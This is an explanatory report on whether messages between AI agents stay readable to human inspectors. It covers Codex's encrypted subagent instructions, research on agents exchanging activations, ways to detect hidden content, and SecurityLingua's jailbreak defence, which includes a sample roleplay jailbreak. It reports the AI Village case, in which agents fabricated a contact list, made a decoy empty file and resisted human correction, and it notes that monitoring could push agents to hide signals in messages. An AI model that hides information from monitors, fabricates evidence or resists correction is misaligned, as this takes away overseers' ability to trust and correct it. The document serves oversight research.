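Since June 2026, OpenAI has also encrypted some of the instructions that one Codex agent gives another. For a large task, a main agent may start several subagents and give each a part of the work. In the log on the user's computer, an entry that used to read "Review the authentication changes and report regressions" is now ciphertext (*Codex Is Still Open Source*, 2026).

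The main agent writes the subagent's instruction on OpenAI's server, which encrypts it and sends it to Codex on the user's computer. Codex stores the encrypted string and returns it when it starts the subagent. The server then decrypts the string and gives the subagent the plain text. *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions*, a French news article, reports that only OpenAI can decrypt these messages and that the log's plain-text field stays empty.

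The change encrypts the instructions without compressing them. They were in ordinary English before the change and presumably still are. OpenAI's documentation for a similar multi-agent service for developers supports this reading. It describes messages between agents as encrypted, but the agents' standing instructions tell them to expect "payload text".

The Codex log still lets users see when a subagent started, which commands it ran, which files it changed and what result it returned. In the developer service, each message also names its sender and recipient. But users can't read the instruction itself, so if a subagent deletes the wrong file, they can't tell whether it misunderstood a sensible instruction or followed a bad one.

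This hides more from users than compaction does. When a provider compacts a conversation, the developer has usually already seen the original messages. An instruction to a subagent is a new message, and here the user never sees the readable version.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that Codex required encryption for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, while the smaller Luna still used readable instructions. GPT-5.5 also required encryption until OpenAI apparently switched it back. Several developers complained that subagents sometimes failed to get their tasks because the server couldn't decrypt the instructions. In one bug report, a user asked OpenAI to save a readable copy alongside the encrypted one.

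OpenAI gave no reason for the change. The Decoder discusses two possibilities. OpenAI may want to stop competitors from training their models on the instructions, or it may want to forward messages between requests without storing readable text on its servers. The second reason would explain why the server needs to send the message to the user's computer, but not why the user can't have a readable copy.

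In OpenAI's developer service, all the agents in a group run on the same model. That removes one of the main technical obstacles to exchanging activations, because the recipient could use the sender's activations without converting them. If OpenAI replaced the encrypted text with encrypted activations, a developer might notice that the strings had changed length but couldn't read either version.

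### Research on agents that exchange activations

Several research groups have built agents that send one another activations in place of some or all of their written messages. The groups want to avoid running the model once for every token of a message. They also want to keep information that text loses, since each token records only the model's final choice and not the alternatives or their probabilities.

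The simplest method sends one vector. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), Ramesh and Li run a first model on its input and copy the activation of the last token from a middle layer. They then pause a second model partway through its own input and combine the two activations:

$$h_B' = f(h_A, h_B)$$

Here $h_A$ is the first model's activation and $h_B$ is the second model's. The function $f$ can add them, average them or replace $h_B$ with $h_A$. The second model then continues from $h_B'$ and writes its answer as usual.

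Ramesh and Li report improvements of up to 27% over agents that communicate in ordinary language, with less than a quarter of the computation. The method needs no training if the two models' activations are similar enough. Otherwise, developers can train a linear map on general text to convert one model's activations into a form that suits the other. A single vector may be enough to convey a hint or a conclusion, but these tests don't show that it could replace a page of instructions. The single vector that Ardoin and colleagues used worked much less well than a full instruction on new tasks.

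In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the sending agent pass on its last-layer activations, one vector for each token of the message it would otherwise have written. They train the receiving agent to use these vectors, then train the sender to produce a much shorter series. The shorter messages made communication up to 24 times faster while keeping performance competitive. The method can also work between different models, but only after training, whereas any two models that know English can exchange written messages immediately.

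*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a method that requires no training. A model normally turns its last-layer activation into a token, then takes that token's embedding as its next input. LatentMAS skips the token. It uses a fixed linear map to convert the activation into something resembling an embedding and feeds that back into the model. The agent can take many such steps without generating any text.

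The next agent then receives the first one's keys and values from every layer and puts them in front of its own, so it can attend to the earlier agent's work as if it had processed that material itself. Only the last agent in the chain writes its answer in ordinary language. LatentMAS passes on everything the previous agent stored, whereas a gist model compresses an instruction into a few positions.

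The sender and recipient therefore need layers of the same shape, and the simplest way to make sure both can use the same activations is to use the same model for both. Zou, Yang and colleagues tested copies of open Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, giving each copy a different role. Across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, they report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than with written messages or a single model. LatentMAS also produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens than agents that wrote to one another, and ran about four times faster.

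Speed is a better measure of the savings than token count, because steps that produce no tokens still take computation. The messages are also large. LLaMA-7B's keys and values take about half a megabyte per token at 16 bits per number. This size matters little when all the agents run on one machine, but it matters more when they send messages over a network.

The comparisons may also overstate the advantage of activation exchange, since agents that write out all their reasoning are slow partly because they write too much. A fairer baseline would be a short message in plain language or in BabelTele, which also works between models from different companies.

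Commercial services reuse activations in one limited way, when they store a prompt between requests. OpenAI says this works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. The request therefore still contains the text, and an inspector can read it.

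## What an inspector can check

An inspector who expands a compressed prompt gets a guess at what it means. Other checks don't require a translation, but the best of them depend on records that someone has to start keeping before anything goes wrong.

### Running the compressor again

If a company saves the readable source of every prompt, the compressed version, and the exact compressor and settings it used, an inspector can run the compressor on the source again and compare the result with the saved version. If the two are identical, the source accounts for everything in the compressed prompt. If they differ, someone has changed one of the texts or the company recorded the wrong settings.

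Repeating a compression works best when the compressor makes no random choices. LLMLingua-2, for example, should return the same words whenever it runs with the same software on the same hardware. Models that write shorthand usually pick tokens partly at random, but an inspector who controls the model can repeat their choices by using the same random seed. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026), a study of agents that exchange activations, repeating a run with identical settings reproduced the output bit for bit.

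They used a single graphics processor, though. Other hardware may round numbers slightly differently, which could change the outcome for a word whose score is close to the cutoff. Soft prompts are harder to reproduce because their vectors depend on the random starting point of the training. A customer also can't rerun a commercial model that its provider has withdrawn, or see inside OpenAI's encrypted compaction item to compare its contents.

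A match doesn't prove that the sender started from the saved source. Two opposite rules about deleting accounts can shrink to the same fragment, so a sender could log the harmless one, send the other and still pass the check. The record therefore has to be made when the message is sent, and the sender shouldn't be able to edit it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends logging every agent's actions, messages and intermediate outputs under an identity unique to that agent.

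A match also doesn't show how the reader model interpreted the prompt. A compressor that deletes "not" passes every time, because it deletes the same word again.

Some messages never had a readable source, because the agent wrote directly in shorthand or passed on its activations, as in LatentMAS. The inspector then has no source text to run the compressor on, so the alternative is to rerun the sending agent on its original inputs. This could confirm which agent produced the message, but the inspector still couldn't read it.

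### Comparing behaviour

To find out what compression did to the reader model, an inspector can give it the same inputs with the readable source and with the compressed prompt, then compare the answers. Rare differences are hard to find this way. Suppose the two prompts lead to different behaviour on one input in 10,000. The probability that 1,000 random tests all miss the difference is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905.$$

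The inspector would therefore miss the difference about 90% of the time. The inspector would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding it, while a service that handles a million requests a day would encounter it about 100 times daily.

This calculation assumes that one answer is enough to reveal the difference, but often it isn't, because models can answer the same question differently each time. If a model refuses a request one time in ten with the old prompt and one time in five with the new one, the inspector needs about 200 answers with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test.

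An inspector with the source can do much better by choosing the tests. If the source forbids refunds of more than $1500, the inspector can ask for $1501 in many wordings and should quickly discover whether the rule was lost. But this finds only problems that the inspector thinks to look for. If someone added a hidden instruction that takes effect only when a customer mentions a certain product, nothing in the source would suggest testing for it.

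### Swapping one message for another

Even without a source, an inspector can test whether a message makes a difference. Zhang and Emu ran this test on Qwen3 models that passed on their activations using LatentMAS. The receiving model attempted problems with the sender's message, with no message, and with a message about a different problem of about the same length. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no message.

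| Model and test | Message about this problem | Message about another problem | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

A message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by about six points, and the right content made up for most of that loss. This is why the messages seem to have had almost no effect in the first row. An inspector who looked only at the total would have wrongly concluded that the reader model was unaffected by the messages.

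On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the messages helped both models. When the message was about a different problem, the smaller model kept more than half of its gain and the larger model kept most of its gain. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than the sender's work on the problem. The samples were small, with 40 to 100 problems per row, and the difference in the last row could be due to chance.

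Zhang and Emu also replaced the sender's message with one that the receiving model had produced for itself, using the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored two points higher with its own message than with the sender's. The difference could also be chance, but the result provides no evidence that the sender contributed anything the receiver couldn't have worked out alone.

An inspector could use the same method on compressed instructions by replacing one customer's prompt with another's and watching which behaviours change. This might show that a prompt affects refunds, for example, but not what the refund rule is.

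### Perplexity alarms

An automatic alarm can flag any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold, but it can't be used to tell what the text means. It would easily catch BabelTele, whose perplexity is far above that of ordinary prose, but it would also flag harmless text that a language model predicts badly, such as unusual code, lists of product numbers, or messages that switch between languages.

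*SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. The filter reduced the average success rate across four kinds of attack and three models from 35% to 21%. It stopped nearly all the attacks that used strings found by gradient-based search. The success rate of attacks written by another language model fell from 71% to 17% on GPT-3.5, but only from 34% to 30% on GPT-4.

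The filter also rejected 8.3% of ordinary exam questions, including 18.6% of the maths problems in GSM8K. At that overall rate, it would flag about 830 of 10,000 harmless messages. If one message in 10,000 concealed something, an inspector would have to look through hundreds of false alarms to find it, assuming the filter had flagged it.

A perplexity alarm may miss some compressed prompts. The fragment "delete account without approval" resembles an ordinary command, so its perplexity may not be unusual even though the missing "not" reverses the rule. A search can also produce fluent prompts that don't reveal their task, as RLPrompt did. Soft prompts contain no tokens, so they have no perplexity to measure. The alarm is most useful where every message is supposed to be plain prose, because a flagged message then probably breaks the rules, whatever it means.

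Reid and colleagues warn that monitoring may also make the problem worse by pushing agents to hide information in messages that look normal. They recommend keeping the monitor's scores out of any training, so that agents don't learn to avoid triggering alarms. They also suggest having a program paraphrase messages before delivery, which removes many hidden signals but not all. However, paraphrasing makes the inspector's job harder, because it adds another step at which a rule could change or disappear.

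### Using compression to expose a request

SecurityLingua drops tokens to make a prompt easier to inspect. Jailbreaks often hide a harmful request in a long story, and a compressor that removes the story can expose the request. Like LLMLingua-2, SecurityLingua uses an encoder to estimate the probability that each word is worth keeping, but its training examples kept the words that expressed the user's intention. It keeps every word with a probability above 0.5. A program then adds those words to the system prompt and leaves the user's message unchanged.

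In one example, a user asks the model to play a character in a detective novel who deals in forbidden goods and never turns down a mission. The compressor reduces this to "devise a theoretical plan for selling these illegal goods online". The system prompt then describes this to the model as what the user wants.

Li and colleagues trained the compressor on about 221,000 examples, nearly half of them malicious. Other language models produced the examples by shortening long prompts or padding out short ones. GPT-4o refused to process about 74% of the malicious prompts, so the researchers used less restricted models for them.

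| Defence | Average success of attacks | Ordinary questions refused by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | not reported |
| Perplexity filter | 21% | 8.3% |
| Checking many shortened copies of the prompt | 4% | 3.8% |
| SecurityLingua | 1% | 0% |

Checking many copies added about 9,000 tokens per prompt, while SecurityLingua added 32 tokens and about 25 milliseconds. GPT-4's average score on the ordinary questions rose slightly with SecurityLingua, from 69.7 to 72.0. Most of the rise came from GSM8K, where GPT-4 scored 50.5 without any defence, which is strangely low for that model.

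These are good results, but the reader models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all long out of date. The ordinary questions came from school maths and exams, so they don't show how the method treats harmless requests that sound suspicious, such as those from a novelist. Attackers can also write text designed to make a compressor keep or drop the wrong words.

SecurityLingua is useful to an inspector because the words it extracts all come from the user's message. The inspector can compare them with the full message and see what the compressor left out, such as a "not". But SecurityLingua needs a message made of words, so it can't help with vectors, and Li and colleagues didn't test it on shorthand.

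### Whether messages should have to be readable

Some researchers would rather keep messages readable than improve the tools for inspecting unreadable ones. Reid and colleagues expect human oversight to suffer if agents' reasoning and communication become illegible. Current agents use human language because they learned from human text, which Reid and colleagues consider partly luck. Further training could favour more efficient forms of communication. They describe this as a collective action problem for the industry, presumably because a company that keeps its agents readable could lose business to one that doesn't.

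*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) argues that two agents may understand each other by exchanging activations, but a shared human language also lets bystanders follow the exchange. Inspectors are bystanders in this sense, as are customers affected by the agents' decisions.

*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of 287 papers and eight policy documents, found that regulators are interested in readable instructions for similar reasons. People without technical training can read a system prompt, and a company can change one without retraining its model. A US executive order of July 2025 lets companies that sell language models to the federal government disclose their system prompts as evidence of political neutrality. The European Union's voluntary code of practice, published the same month, asks developers of the most advanced models to give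 evaluators the system prompt as part of a fuller specification.

In the review, Neumann and colleagues also caution against relying on such text. They say these policies assume that people can infer a system's purpose and predict its behaviour from its instructions. The research doesn't reliably support either assumption. Models may follow some rules and ignore others, lose track of instructions in long conversations, or respond differently when the same rules appear in another order. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control" if regulators check the wording and never test the behaviour.

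One recommendation is to keep a record of each version of a prompt and link the disclosed text to evidence of what the system does. The European code doesn't require a history of changes, so a disclosed prompt can soon be out of date. With compression, a company could also disclose the readable source while its model receives a shorter version.

By contrast, *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that communication between machines should serve their tasks and keep their internal states synchronized, and that making it presentable to people is a separate aim. It also argues that natural language can leave agents with different understandings of a shared task. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of agents that exchange activations, adds that ordinary messages are full of politeness and hedging, and contain vague references such as "the previous step" that the receiving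 agent has to work out.

Zhu and colleagues argue that full sentences and connecting words mainly help human readers, so a message for a model can leave them out. They point out that people already give up fluent prose for efficiency in telegrams, mathematical notation and code. The comparison is fair for efficiency, but anyone can look up the conventions of those notations. BabelTele deliberately has no codebook, and a soft prompt can't have one in any ordinary sense.

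Politeness and vague references are good reasons to make messages shorter and more precise, which can be done in plain language. The stronger argument for exchanging activations is that they can carry information that no reasonably short text could. In that case, requiring readable messages means giving up that information, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the messages can cause the agents to do.

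According to *Beyond tokens*, a common compromise is for agents to use natural language where people need to check their work, as in final answers and justifications, and to exchange activations in between. But an instruction to delete a customer's account is also a message between agents, so it would be sent as activations. An inspector who can read only the final report would learn about the instruction only if the reporting agent happened to mention it.

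Each message could also carry a readable label. Reid and colleagues suggest that every handoff between agents should state the sender, the recipient, the task and the relevant context, which would let people follow the work without examining each message in full. If the message itself is unreadable, though, an inspector cannot check the label by reading the message. A vector labelled "review these accounts" could lead the next agent to delete them, so the inspector would still have to test the agent's behaviour.

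### Readable messages that mislead

One objection to requiring readable messages is that they can be false or persuade the reader of a wrong answer. Li, Yang and colleagues measured this in *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026). Agents first answered a question independently, then one received a message from another and could revise its answer. The table covers medical exam questions that exactly one of the two agents, both running on Qwen3-4B, answered correctly at first.

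| What the agent received | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but a chance to revise | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| The other agent's answer | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| The answer with full written reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% |
| Activations, sent with StateBridge | 54.3% | 71.6% |
| Activations, sent with LatentMAS | 69.8% | 32.8% |

Agents given full reasoning corrected about twice as many wrong answers as agents given only the answer, but they also abandoned more than half of their right ones. The same trade-off appeared in science and maths questions. When the researchers told agents to verify messages more systematically, the agents kept more right answers but corrected fewer wrong ones.

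Both the readable messages and the activations misled the agents, who lost more right answers with LatentMAS than with written reasoning. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect unreadable messages to lead to fewer bad decisions.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, an experiment in which several agents share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Claude Sonnet couldn't find the list and created an empty file whose name made it look like an export of the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

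Readability didn't prevent this failure, and the agents resisted correction even when it came in plain language. But observers could see what the agents were looking for and tell them that it didn't exist. Someone could also open the file, find it empty and trace it to the agent that had made it. If the agents had passed the same false belief as activations, observers would have seen four agents searching their files but wouldn't have known why.

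A model's written reasoning can also differ from what it does. Reid and colleagues acknowledge this and still consider written reasoning one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. An inspector can use even a misleading sentence. If an agent writes "I will delete accounts only after approval" and then deletes one without it, the inspector can quote the sentence, ask the developer to explain it and compare it with the deletion log. With a vector, the inspector would first have to defend the method used to turn it into words, and the developer could reasonably reply that the translation was wrong.

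Volume is still a problem, because agents can produce far more text than people can read. Software can search and summarise it, but a summary may leave out the one message that mattered. Reid and colleagues propose testing reviewers on finished work by asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in. The same test could compare reviewers who have plain messages with others who have only compressed ones and the tools to expand them.
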